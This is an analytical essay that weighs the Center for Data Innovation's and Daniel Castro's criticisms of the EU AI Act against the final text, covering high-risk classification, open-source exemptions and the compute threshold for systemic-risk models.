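# The Center for Data Innovation on the final EU AI Act

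## The Center for Data Innovation and the December 2023 deal

The Center for Data Innovation is a technology-policy research group within the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington. When negotiators agreed on the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) in December 2023, Daniel Castro, ITIF's vice president and the Center's director, called the law premature in an ITIF statement (ITIF, 2023). Three months later, he criticised it in more detail for the Center in *The EU's AI Act Creates Regulatory Complexity for Open-Source AI* (Castro, 2024). He objected to the law's rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, and for open-source AI, which developers make freely available to the public.

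### The Center, ITIF and Castro

Robert Atkinson founded ITIF in 2006. On its website, ITIF describes itself as an independent, nonprofit and nonpartisan research and educational institute, and it lists the Center among its policy centers, alongside those for clean energy, competition policy and the life sciences. ITIF "advances public policies that accelerate technological innovation and opposes policies that inhibit it". Its principles allow regulation that serves reasonable public goals with as little harm to innovation as possible. Still, a think tank with those principles was likely to be suspicious of a broad new law on AI.

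According to its *About the Center*, the Center for Data Innovation has staff in Washington, London and Brussels, and develops and promotes policies meant to get the most out of data-driven innovation. It therefore does advocacy as well as research.

Castro joined ITIF in 2007, after working as an IT analyst at the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's audit agency, and later founded the Center. *Daniel Castro*, a profile from the Wilson Center, another Washington research institute, lists him as both vice president of ITIF and director of the Center. In May 2026 he succeeded Atkinson as ITIF's president. ITIF's announcement (2026) describes him as the Center's former director, but the biography in ITIF's *Daniel Castro* still lists him as director. Strictly, the December 2023 statement is ITIF's and the March 2024 article is the Center's, but both come from Castro, so it is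 reasonable to read them as a single line of criticism.

### Who pays for ITIF

Three days after the deal, *A lot of people aren't happy with Europe's new AI Act* (Meyer, 2023), a newsletter from the business magazine Fortune, covered the "tech lobbyists and rights activists" whom the deal had disappointed. It gave Castro's view first and introduced him as vice president of the "Microsoft/Amazon/Meta/Google/Apple-funded" foundation.

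ITIF's disclosure supports the label. *Our Supporters* lists the donors that gave ITIF more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year. In July 2026, the list included all five companies Fortune named (Google through its parent, Alphabet), as well as Anthropic, NVIDIA, Intel, Samsung and SpaceX. It also included companies outside the technology industry, such as Pfizer, Boeing, Walmart, AT&T and Disney, along with the Smith Richardson Foundation and one anonymous donor. The list gives no amounts, so it doesn't show what share of ITIF's budget comes from AI companies. It also doesn't show who gave in 2023, and the evidence here for that year is Fortune's description.

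An organisation can take corporate money and still be "nonpartisan", which in American usage means that it takes no side between political parties. "Independent" is a larger claim. ITIF says that its code of ethics includes editorial independence, but whether it is independent in practice cannot be judged from its donor list. Donors Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft have an interest in the Act because they all develop general-purpose models, and it places duties on companies that offer such models in Europe. That interest is a good reason to check Castro's claims against the text of the law, but it does not determine whether any of them is true.

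### What the Act regulates

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. Such a proposal becomes law only when the elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopt the same text. Each first settles its own position, and negotiators from both then meet with the Commission to work out a compromise in talks called trilogues.

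At the centre of the Act is a ranking of AI systems by risk, which depends mostly on what people use them for. The European Commission's *AI Act* sets out four levels:

- **Unacceptable risk.** The Act bans these practices outright. Among the original eight are social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases.
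- **High risk.** Companies may sell these systems, but only if they meet a long list of requirements. Software that scores exams or decides who gets a loan belongs here.
- **Limited risk.** These systems carry duties of transparency. Castro's example is a system intended to interact directly with individuals.
- **Minimal risk.** This is everything else, and the Act adds no comparable requirements for it.

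Most of the Act's obligations apply to high-risk systems, and a system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. First, a system is high-risk if it is a product covered by existing EU safety rules, or a safety component of one, and those rules require an outside body to assess the product before sale. The Commission gives the example of AI in robot-assisted surgery. Second, an annex to the Act lists high-risk uses in fields such as hiring, education, essential services, law enforcement and migration.

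A use on that list does not settle the matter. Under Article 6 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a system stays out of the category if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights and fits one of four descriptions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already finished;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
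- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or puts its name on it, makes this judgment itself. It must document its reasoning, register the system and show the documentation to the authorities on request. This exception never applies to systems that profile people.

Software that sorts CVs for employers is one of the Commission's examples of high risk. The company selling it must run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use, covering foreseeable misuse as well as the intended purpose. Its training data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, to the best extent possible, free of errors, and the company must examine the data for likely bias. It must write technical documentation before the software goes on sale, build in automatic logging, and give employers instructions that state how accurate the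 software is and where it is known to fail. The design must allow a person at the employer to understand the output, disregard it or stop the system. The software must also meet requirements for robustness and cybersecurity.

The company then puts the software through a conformity assessment, a formal check that it meets these requirements. It signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark also used on toys and appliances, and registers the system. It keeps the documentation for ten years. If it later finds that the software breaks the rules, it must fix, disable, withdraw or recall it. Small companies may submit simplified technical documentation.

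The Act also places obligations on deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems. The European Parliament's press release on the deal, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, lists a mandatory assessment of the effects on fundamental rights, which extends to banking and insurance. It also lists a right for citizens to complain about AI systems and to receive explanations of decisions that affect their rights. The negotiators set maximum fines of €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover for banned practices, and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches.

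### The two tiers for general-purpose models

A ranking by use has an obvious gap, because a model that can draft an email, screen a CV or write code has no single use to rank. This gap mattered little in April 2021 but a great deal by 2023. In *Statement by Commissioner Breton*, Breton (2023), the EU commissioner responsible for the law, said that large general-purpose models had become prominent during the negotiations and that legislators had adjusted the proposal to deal with them.

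They did so with two tiers. The lower tier applies to providers of general-purpose models as a class. Under Article 53 they must:

- keep technical documentation of the model, including how they trained and tested it, and hand it to the authorities on request;
- give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
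- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

Open-source models are exempt from the first two of these duties, unless they fall into the upper tier.

That upper tier is for models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if the computing power used to train it exceeds a set threshold. Article 55 adds four duties for providers of these models. They must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. Parliament's press release in December also mentioned reports on energy efficiency, which are not among the duties in Article 55 as adopted.

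Neither article defines in detail a good evaluation or a sufficient summary. The Act leaves that to codes of practice, which outside experts and companies draw up with help from the Commission's new AI Office. Until European technical standards exist, a provider may rely on such a code to show that it complies. A provider that chooses not to sign must demonstrate compliance by other adequate means, which the Commission assesses.

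### The last three days of talks

Parliament and the Council had been negotiating for almost six months when the final round opened on the afternoon of 6 December 2023. The round took more than 37 hours of discussion over two sessions. The news service Agence Europe reported what each session settled.

Negotiators took up general-purpose models first, in a 22-hour sitting. France, Germany and Italy had pressed for codes of conduct instead of binding rules. The deal included codes, but only to help companies comply with binding rules, and Agence Europe judged that Parliament's approach had prevailed. The law firm Gibson Dunn saw more of a compromise. In *The EU Agrees on a Path Forward for the AI Act* (2023), it pointed out that Parliament had preferred equal obligations for all such models, and that the Commission had first suggested tiers, with heavier duties for some models. Both accounts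 can be right, since Parliament secured binding duties but gave ground on how many models would carry the heavier ones.

The second session began on Friday morning and dealt with banned practices and national security. EPIC, an American privacy group, reported in *EU Lawmakers Clinch Deal on Landmark Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2023) that police use of biometric surveillance had already held up the talks the previous month. The negotiators still had not agreed on the list of bans when Agence Europe went to press on Friday with *After more than 32 hours of discussions*.

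Parliament wanted a complete ban on real-time remote biometric identification in public places, which in practice mostly means live facial recognition. The Council insisted on exceptions and got them. With prior authorisation, police may use the technology to search for victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking, to prevent a specific and present terrorist threat, or to find suspects in a defined list of serious crimes. The Council also secured an exemption for military and defence uses, and a procedure that lets police in urgent cases deploy a high-risk tool before it has passed its conformity assessment.

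The negotiators also had to decide how broad the high-risk category should be. Critics had complained that it would cover too much, and the four-part exception in Article 6 was the response.

### From deal to law

ITIF's statement is dated 8 December, the day of the deal, so Castro could respond to the announcement and earlier drafts but not to a finished text. On 14 December, Gibson Dunn was still warning clients that the final wording was not public and that its own analysis relied on public reports. Technical meetings to complete the text continued after the political agreement. The statement is therefore evidence of what ITIF thought about legislating on AI at the time, but much weaker evidence about the quality of particular provisions. The Center's March article is stronger evidence on the provisions because Castro quotes them at length, although under provisional numbers. Article 52c,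 for example, became Article 53.

The member states' ambassadors endorsed the deal on 2 February 2024. Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement* cited a source who said that few last-minute changes had been made, even though France and Germany, among others, had argued for looser requirements in the preceding weeks. European Sources Online's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2024) gives the later dates. Parliament voted for the Act on 13 March, nine days after the Center published Castro's article, and the Council followed on 21 May. The Act was published on 12 July 2024 and entered into force on 1 August.

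Entry into force started the clock, but few duties applied at once. The original timetable is in Article 113, which a British law firm reproduces in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*:

| Date | What was to start applying |
| --- | --- |
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, the oversight bodies and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining rules, including those for high-risk uses on the Act's list, and fines for providers of general-purpose models |
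| 2 August 2027 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

Providers of general-purpose models thus had a year in which the duties applied but the Commission could not yet fine them. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law published nine days before the first of the two original high-risk dates, postponed the rules for listed uses to 2 December 2027 and those for products to 2 August 2028, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*.

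## What the Center said about the deal and the high-risk rules

Castro's two-paragraph statement on the December 2023 deal argued that the EU should have waited. AI was developing so fast, he wrote in ITIF's release, that lawmakers "should have hit pause on any legislation" until they better understood what they were regulating. He thought badly conceived laws were at least as likely to have unintended consequences as badly conceived technology, and were usually harder to fix. He also argued that existing laws already applied to AI and that it was too soon to know which new rules it might need. He wanted the EU to focus on winning "the innovation race, not the regulation race". Commissioner Breton took the opposite view that night, calling the Act a "launchpad" for European startups and researchers. ITIF's *EU Clinches Deal on Landmark AI Act*, posted the next day, repeats Castro's text without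 additions.

Castro made general claims about timing and did not name any provision of the Act. He did not mention high-risk systems or general-purpose models, and he could have said the same about almost any broad AI law.

### Whether the EU legislated too early

The claim that lawmakers did not understand AI well enough has some support, mostly for general-purpose models. Bruegel's *The European Union AI Act*, an early 2024 analysis from a Brussels economics think tank, describes the Act as essentially product safety law, which suits single-purpose products but fits general-purpose models badly. Bruegel counted more than a dozen implementing acts and guidelines the Commission still had to write, and thought these would decide whether the Act proved premature. Gabriele Mazzini, the principal author of the draft Act, was harsher. He said in a 2025 interview, quoted in Silicon Continent's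 *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, that alarmism and time pressure do not produce solid laws.

But a legislature does not have to foresee how a technology will develop before regulating it. Two weeks before the deal, CEPS (2023), another Brussels think tank, described adaptive regulation, in which the law sets broad, slow-changing principles and goals, and an expert institution can update the detailed rules. The Act partly follows this pattern. Under Article 7, reproduced in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, the Commission can add or remove high-risk uses in Annex III without reopening the whole law. It can add a use only within the eight areas already listed, and only if the risk is at least as great as that of the uses already there.

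Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, thought the deal was worth having. Two days after it was reached, he wrote in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (Hacker, 2023) that in many respects it struck "a sensible balance" between innovation and the protection of rights and safety. His main complaint was that its rules for general-purpose models were too weak. He argued that if the law leaves the developers of these models alone, the burden moves to the companies that build products on them, and a thousand companies must each correct a fault that the developer could have corrected once.

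This is a good argument against a law that exempts the models, which is close to what France, Germany and Italy had wanted. It is weaker against Castro, who wanted no new law yet and so no new burden for anyone. Answering him requires Hacker's further claim that models already on the market carried safety and cybersecurity risks too serious to leave to self-regulation. Hacker did little to demonstrate this in his short first reaction.

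Castro's point about existing law is true but incomplete. An employer that rejects women because of their sex breaks EU anti-discrimination law whether or not software made the choice. Whether people can enforce such rights is less certain. Tech Policy Press' *Europe Is Looking to Water Down AI Protections. It Should Reinforce Them* cites research by the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, which disputes the assumption that EU law already gives people harmed by AI effective remedies. The article is almost as critical of the Act, because the Act's complaints mechanism does not oblige the authorities to respond or investigate. The research weakens Castro's premise, but it does not show that the Act provided the missing remedies.

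The EU has since amended the Act, which partly tests the claim that bad laws are hard to fix. The first substantive amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, less than two years after the Act itself, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Besides moving deadlines, lawmakers narrowed the product route into the high-risk category, as a comparison of the original wording in the European Commission's *Article 6* with the amended text shows. AI used solely for purposes such as convenience, performance optimisation or quality control no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The EU was therefore able to fix the law, though it did so at the last minute. IAPP's *A view from Brussels*, a column from an association of privacy professionals, raises the question of whether lawmakers could have avoided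 some of the shortcomings by taking a bit more time over the original text.

Castro offered no evidence for the other half of the comparison, that technology is usually easier to fix. It often is when a company runs the software on its own servers and can change it quickly. Fixing a model is much harder once people have downloaded it, and Hacker pointed to studies showing that users can then easily remove its safety layers.

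### A more specific complaint from industry

The technology trade association CCIA Europe shared Castro's impatience with the process. In its statement the day after the deal, *AI Act Negotiations Result in Half-Baked EU Deal* (2023), the association's head, Daniel Friedlaender, said that speed seemed to have prevailed over quality. But the association wanted negotiators to improve the text in the upcoming technical meetings and did not ask for a pause. It objected to stringent obligations for developers of cutting-edge technologies on which many other systems depend, to strict requirements for "certain low-risk AI systems", which it did not specify, and to outright bans on others.

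CCIA Europe also praised the new exemption in Article 6(3), which lets developers show that a system on the high-risk list does not pose a high risk. AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on the social effects of algorithms, called it a major loophole because it gives developers a say in whether the strict rules apply to them. Castro did not mention the exemption, although it bears directly on objections the Center had raised earlier in the year.

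### Patrick Grady's objections of early 2023

Those objections came from Patrick Grady, then a policy analyst at the Center in Brussels. He set them out in a report and an article published within two weeks of each other in early 2023, and again in the ITIF podcast *'Regulation by Outrage' Is a Detriment to Emerging Technologies*. By September 2023 ITIF was introducing him as a former analyst. The podcast seems to have been recorded in the spring, because Grady mentions a letter from "the last week" calling for a stop to AI development.

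Patrick Grady's criticism all predates the deal. He was criticising drafts, so it would be wrong to quote him as giving the Center's verdict on the final text. His ITIF profile, *Patrick Grady*, lists no publication between May 2023 and September 2026. According to the profile, he previously ran the technology practice of a Brussels public affairs consultancy and is now ITIF's Head of European Tech. There is no sign that Hodan Omaar, who co-wrote a filing with him in March 2023 according to the Center for Data Innovation, published anything on the deal or the final text.

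### The definition of AI

The Center had been criticising the Act's definition of AI since Barczentewicz and Mueller's *Report on the definition of 'AI' in the EU AI Regulation* (2021), which called the definition so sweeping that the Act would regulate a broad array of software. Grady developed the point in ITIF's *The AI Act Should Be Technology-Neutral* (2023). Technology neutrality means that the law should not favour or penalise one technology over another. On this view, special rules for AI make sense only where AI brings risks that other software does not. Grady found such risks in uninterpretable machine learning, systems that learn from data in ways people cannot follow. The draft covered much more, including the standard statistical method of linear regression and the statistical programs in spreadsheets.

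The press release for the report, ITIF's *AI Act Should Be Tech-Neutral to Avoid Slowing Innovation* (2023), gives Grady's alternative definition of an AI system as one that uses machine learning to infer how to reach its objectives, "based on parameters unknown to the provider or user". Grady said that if the EU could not fix the scope, it should revisit the legislation entirely, because "poor legislation is worse than no legislation". Castro used much the same reasoning in his December statement.

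Grady's wording has its own problem. In machine learning, parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and its developer normally has them even when nobody can explain what they do. Read literally, the definition could cover a simple regression whose seller keeps its parameters secret, and miss a huge neural network whose developer has published them all. Grady presumably meant systems whose workings nobody understands, but a court would have had to apply the definition as written.

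The EU did not take up his proposal. Article 3(1), quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 6*, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. This definition closely follows the OECD's. It does not require machine learning, and it includes systems that people can fully interpret.

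Hacker, who otherwise welcomed the deal, shared Grady's worry. He observed that a spreadsheet's auto-sum function also has an objective, an input and an output, so only the word "infers" separated AI from ordinary software. He feared that the AI Act would become "a Software Act" unless the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law, narrowed the meaning. Recital 12 of the final text does narrow it, by excluding systems that automatically follow rules written solely by people. In February 2025, the Commission's guidelines on the definition also excluded ordinary spreadsheet software and some established uses of linear regression. Grady's most striking examples are therefore much weaker, though the definition remains far broader than the one he wanted.

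His narrower definition is also unlikely to have been better. In the podcast, Grady said that many public scandals blamed on AI, including a famous one over benefits in Australia, involved "just a simple spreadsheet" in which people had decided how much each input should count. He concluded that rules aimed at the technology would let those people escape accountability. But if simple tools caused the harm, a law limited to uninterpretable machine learning would have missed them. The final Act may miss some of them too, since it excludes systems based on rules written by people.

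### Different risks, same requirements

Grady also objected to the way the Act groups high-risk uses. He said in the podcast that the risks of a government using AI to hand out welfare were "plainly different" from the risks in education, but that the Act treated them as exactly the same.

Grady was right that providers face the same requirements in both fields, because Annex III of the final text lists systems that decide who is eligible for public benefits alongside some systems used in education. The Annex covers only four educational uses: deciding admissions, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education someone should receive, and detecting prohibited behaviour during tests. Losing a university place can do as much harm as losing a benefit, so the difference in risk between the two fields is smaller than Grady suggested. But the potential harm still varies, since the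 list includes both software that marks a minor school test and software that can take away a family's income.

Article 6(3) only partly deals with this, because it sorts systems by their role in a decision and not by how much is at stake. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that a system meeting one of the article's four conditions qualifies for the exemption, with no separate assessment of how serious the risk is. A tool that shows a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions can therefore leave the high-risk category, while the software marking the school test cannot, even if the test matters little.

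Grady made a stronger case against what he called the "ChatGPT amendment". In early 2023, legislators were considering a proposal to classify all AI systems that generate complex text as high-risk. In the Center for Data Innovation's *ChatGPT Amendment Shows the EU is Regulating by Outrage* (2023), Grady listed harmless tools that the proposal would catch, including the writing aid Grammarly and the code generator GitHub Copilot. In the podcast, he said the amendment would treat using ChatGPT to write a birthday card as no less risky than using it to answer an asylum application. He wanted lawmakers to deal with misinformation through laws such as the Digital Services Act, which already covers platforms and search engines.

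He predicted that the amendment would probably not survive, and he was right. Parliament's position, approved in June 2023, put the providers of foundation models under a separate article. Fortune's *Europe's A.I. Act enters the final stretch* (2023) reported that they would have to assess their systems for effects on health, safety and fundamental rights, and mitigate any problems before release. Annex III of the final text has no entry for text generators. It covers AI that helps authorities examine asylum applications but not a program for writing birthday cards, which is the distinction Grady had asked for. He mentioned "a lot of backlash" to the amendment, but there is no evidence of how much his own article contributed.

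### A CV-screening tool under Article 6

A company might sell recruiters software that has learned from past hiring data, compares each CV with a job description, and presents the five best candidates. The software is an AI system because it infers its rankings from data. Annex III applies to it because point 4(a) covers AI for recruitment, in particular "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". The product route in Article 6(1) does not apply because the software is not part of a product such as a medical device.

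The company could try to use the exemption in Article 6(3) by arguing that the software only does preparatory work and a recruiter makes the choice. That would be difficult under the Commission's draft guidelines, which call for a narrow reading of the exemption and don't let a provider avoid the high-risk category simply by adding a human to the process. Software that recommends particular candidates influences the outcome, so it does more than prepare. It probably also counts as profiling, which in EU law means the automated use of personal data to evaluate things like someone's performance at work. Systems that profile people cannot use the exemption.

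Small changes to the product can change the answer, as other examples in the draft show:

| What the tool does | Result under the draft guidelines |
| --- | --- |
| Scores applicants' answers and ranks them for interview | High-risk |
| Organises information from CVs in a database that recruiters can search | Exempt |
| Checks a claimed professional accreditation against an official register | Exempt |
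| Looks for bias in past hiring decisions, using anonymised data | Exempt |
| Helps applicants tailor their own CVs to a vacancy | Not on the list, because the applicant controls its use |

The company also cannot avoid the rules by splitting its product into parts. If it connects the searchable database to a module that ranks the candidates, the combination counts as a single high-risk system under the draft. The company has little leeway in assessing a ranking tool, though AlgorithmWatch is right that the company makes the first judgment about its own product.

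The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026, but Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI* dates even the consultation draft to 19 May. The draft also contains at least one slip. It describes the CV database as a narrow procedural task, which is condition (a) of Article 6(3), but cites condition (d), on preparatory tasks. CCIA Europe complained in 2023 that important details were missing, and this was still partly true more than two years later.

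Grady's definition would have excluded some ranking tools from the Act. Suppose the software were a decision tree, a set of yes-or-no questions learned from the employer's past hires. It would be an AI system under the final text but not under Grady's proposal, because a recruiter could read and interpret it. If the employer had favoured men, the tree could still learn to do the same. Anti-discrimination law would forbid that under either definition, as Castro's point about existing law implies. But a rejected applicant has to suspect discrimination before challenging it, whereas the Act requires the seller to check the training data for bias before any applicant is affected.

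## The Center's reading of the rules for general-purpose and open-source models

The Center's most detailed criticism of the Act was about open-source AI. In November 2023, a few weeks before the deal, Aswin Prabhakar objected in *The EU AI Act Is a Cautionary Tale in Open-Source AI Regulation* that Parliament's draft put "the same stringent requirements" on open models as on closed ones.

That was an accurate account of the draft. Its Article 28b covered what Parliament then called foundation models, whether developers offered them on their own, embedded them in a product or released them under an open-source licence. Developers had to mitigate risks, govern their data and keep documentation for ten years, among other things.

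Prabhakar's example was BLOOM, a multilingual language model built by a consortium of 1,000 researchers, most of them academics. When no single company is responsible for a model, it is unclear who would keep its documents for a decade. Prabhakar also thought the draft implied a duty to hire outside auditors, which would be a needless expense for a model that any expert can already inspect.

The question about BLOOM is a good one, but it concerns who should do the paperwork and doesn't show that the paperwork is unnecessary. A consortium that can organise a thousand people to train a model can probably appoint someone to handle it. The point about auditors is weaker, because outsiders can test an open model but don't have to, and they can learn little about its training data from its published parameters.

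Prabhakar also cited a Stanford study that scored models against the draft. Major open models did better on disclosing their training data and computing power, while closed models did better on requirements related to deployment. Prabhakar concluded that the EU should regulate high-risk applications and leave the underlying models alone. The study gives about as much support to a different conclusion, that a duty to disclose this information would be a small burden on open developers if they already disclose most of it. Regulating only applications is also open to Hacker's objection that it moves the burden to the companies that build on the models.

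### What the negotiators changed

The EU fixed a good part of these mistakes within weeks, though Prabhakar had thought it unlikely to fix them in time. The final text exempts open models without systemic risk from both documentation duties, and the duty to evaluate models does not apply to them.

A consortium like BLOOM's that released a model today under a qualifying licence would therefore have two main duties left, the copyright policy and the summary of training content. Twenty months after Prabhakar asked who in the consortium would have to carry them out, the European Commission (2025) answered in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. It is usually the coordinator and sometimes the consortium itself, and regulators must look at each case. People who later adapt someone else's model become its providers only if they change it significantly.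 The Commission's rough test is whether the change used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Even then, they document only their own modification.

### Castro's reading of the exemption

By March 2024 Castro was reading the agreed text, so his complaint was smaller than Prabhakar's. An exemption for open-source AI now existed, and he argued that it was narrow. He quoted the provisions under numbers that the EU later changed:

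| Subject | Castro's number | Final number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Systems and models solely for research | Article 2(5a) | Article 2(6) |
| Open-source AI systems | Article 2(5g) | Article 2(12) |
| Open-source components of high-risk systems | Article 28(2b) | Article 25(4) |
| Documentation for open general-purpose models | Article 52c(-2) | Article 53(2) |
| Representatives for open general-purpose models | Article 52ca(5) | Article 54(6) |
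| What counts as monetisation | Recital 60i+1 | Recital 103 |
| Contesting systemic-risk status | Recital 60o | Recital 112 |

For AI systems, as opposed to models, the open-source exemption in Article 2(12) is even narrower than Castro said. He wrote that the bans and the high-risk rules still apply to open-source systems, but he left out the transparency rules, now in Article 50, although his appendix reprints the clause that keeps them in force. An open-source chatbot must still tell people they are talking to a machine. Osborne (2025), in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, a guide from Linux Foundation Europe, points out that this leaves only minimal-risk systems exempt, and they have no obligations under the Act anyway.

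Castro slightly understated the exemption for open-source models. He mentioned that their developers may skip the documentation for the AI Office, but not that they may also skip the separate information for companies that build on the models.

He warned that a company would lose the exemption if it sold technical support or covered its costs with targeted advertising. That was a fair warning when he wrote it, and ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 103* lists technical support as a form of monetisation. The Commission's later guidelines are more generous. Under them, paid support rules out the exemption only if users must buy it or the model doesn't work without it, so a developer can give a model away and sell optional help or a premium version. Advertising rules it out if the model is available only on the provider's own ad-funded site. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* states that the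 guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could return to the stricter wording.

Under the guidelines, a developer who forbids commercial use, or requires companies with many users to get a separate licence, does not qualify. Prabhakar's example of an open-source model from a large company was Meta's Llama 2, whose licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get a separate one.

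Castro also weakened his own complaint by conceding that there is "no reason the rules should favor or penalize open-source business models" and that a company developing an open model by itself would face the same compliance work as for a proprietary one. The claim about compliance work is wrong for models below the systemic-risk tier, because the exemption depends on the licence and on what the developer publishes, not on who the developer is. The principle of neutrality is reasonable, but it implies that the EU did not need to grant the exemption at all, which makes it hard to object that the exemption is narrow. His remaining concern is for decentralised projects with no company behind them, and there he claimed only that complex rules "might" make it harder to bring open-source AI to the EU.

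### Representatives and the research "loophole"

Castro wrote that providers of models with systemic risk, including open ones, must appoint an authorised representative to deal with the authorities. Article 54, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires this only of providers established outside the EU. Those providers need a representative even for a model without systemic risk, unless that model is open source. The representative checks that the provider has met its obligations and keeps the technical documentation for ten years, so a much reduced form of Prabhakar's ten-year rule remains. It must also end the arrangement and tell the AI Office if it has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules.

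Castro thought the Act was too lenient on research. It exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Castro objected that a university could release such a model under an open licence and a company could then use it commercially, creating "a loophole" around the safety rules.

The research exclusion creates no loophole for applications. A company that builds a university's model into software for screening CVs is the provider of a high-risk system and must meet all the requirements. Whether the model itself is excluded depends on whether research was its "sole purpose". Under the definitions in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, someone can be a provider even if they charge nothing, and the Commission's guidelines treat uploading a model to a public repository for download as placing it on the market. A university that does this will struggle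 to argue that research was the sole purpose. The separate exclusion for research and testing ends when the model reaches the market.

Specialists disagree about how much research this leaves outside the Act. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules*, a guide from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, places many models developed for scientific purposes entirely outside it. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns researchers that the Act may unintentionally cover ordinary academic work. There could still be a gap if a model really was for research only and a company later adapted it so lightly that nobody counted as its provider, but that is much less than Castro claimed.

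### The compute threshold

The open-source exemption does not cover models classed as posing systemic risk. Castro described this category as covering any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic, and called the cutoff "an arbitrary threshold not based on any specific known risk".

A common rule of thumb shows which models the threshold covers:

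training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the fragments of text a model learns from. The 6 is there because processing each token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how the parameters should change takes about four more.

- With 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the result is 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold.
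- With 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, it is 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost four times the threshold.

The smaller model would exceed the threshold at about 24 trillion tokens with the same number of parameters. Under the guidelines, its developer must count not only the main training run but also fine-tuning and the computing power used to generate private synthetic data, even data the developer discards. Estimates may be off by up to 30%.

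Castro's main error is overlooking that crossing the threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue in that notification that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. It might show, for example, that the model is much less capable than the most advanced ones. Castro reprinted the recital on this right in his appendix but did not mention it in his article. The right is limited, though, because the provider has to make the case. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end only when the provider hears of the decision. If the Commission disagrees, they apply from when the model met the threshold.

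The best argument for counting compute is that a developer can do it before training starts. A company planning a large training run knows roughly how much hardware it has set aside, but it cannot test the model's capabilities until the model exists. The threshold also spares small developers. When the law was new, the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of a run large enough to reach it at tens of millions of euros, and only a handful of companies were developing models in this tier.

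In August 2026, the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, by Michelle Lopes Maldonado, argued at length against relying on compute, because it measures effort rather than ability. Better training methods produce the same ability with less compute. Developers can also distil a large model by training a small one to imitate it, which gives the small model much of the large one's ability with little compute. The EU's guidelines make this problem worse by leaving the compute used to train the large model out of the small one's total. Reasoning models also do much of their computing when they answer a question, after training has ended.

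The threshold also covers more models each year. Osborne cites the research group Epoch AI's count of 25 models above 10^25 FLOP by February 2025. Maldonado cites Epoch's projection that by 2030 more than 200 models will exceed 10^26 FLOP, the higher threshold in several American laws.

Castro was therefore right about the number, since nothing in particular happens to a model at 10^25 FLOP, but wrong to suggest that the choice had no rationale. The EU used compute as a stand-in for capability, and under recital 111, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of capability and systemic risk. Compute may no longer meet that standard. The Commission calls it "an imperfect proxy" in explaining a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, which it uses to decide which models count as general-purpose.

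The Act requires the Commission to update the 10^25 threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. Maldonado credits the EU with this flexibility and with the right to contest the presumption. But the threshold in the European Commission's *Article 51* was still 10^25 in July 2026.

### From "pause" to advice

By September 2024 the Act was in force, and the Center had stopped arguing about whether the EU should have passed it. The AI Office was consulting on the Code of Practice for general-purpose models. In the Center for Data Innovation's *Submission to the Multi-stakeholder Consultation ‘Future-Proof AI Act’*, the Center made six recommendations to the Office:

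- require different levels of disclosure for different audiences;
- take account of existing laws that may already meet the Act's requirements;
- base risk categories and tests on international work;
- separate actual from speculative risk;
- state that the Code's core focus is to promote AI innovation and adoption;
- develop the Code in stages, starting from what is technically feasible.

The Center now accepted the duties and asked for a workable version of them, whereas Castro had earlier called to "hit pause". It left blank the parts of the consultation on measures to reduce risk and on companies' internal governance, including how they report serious incidents.

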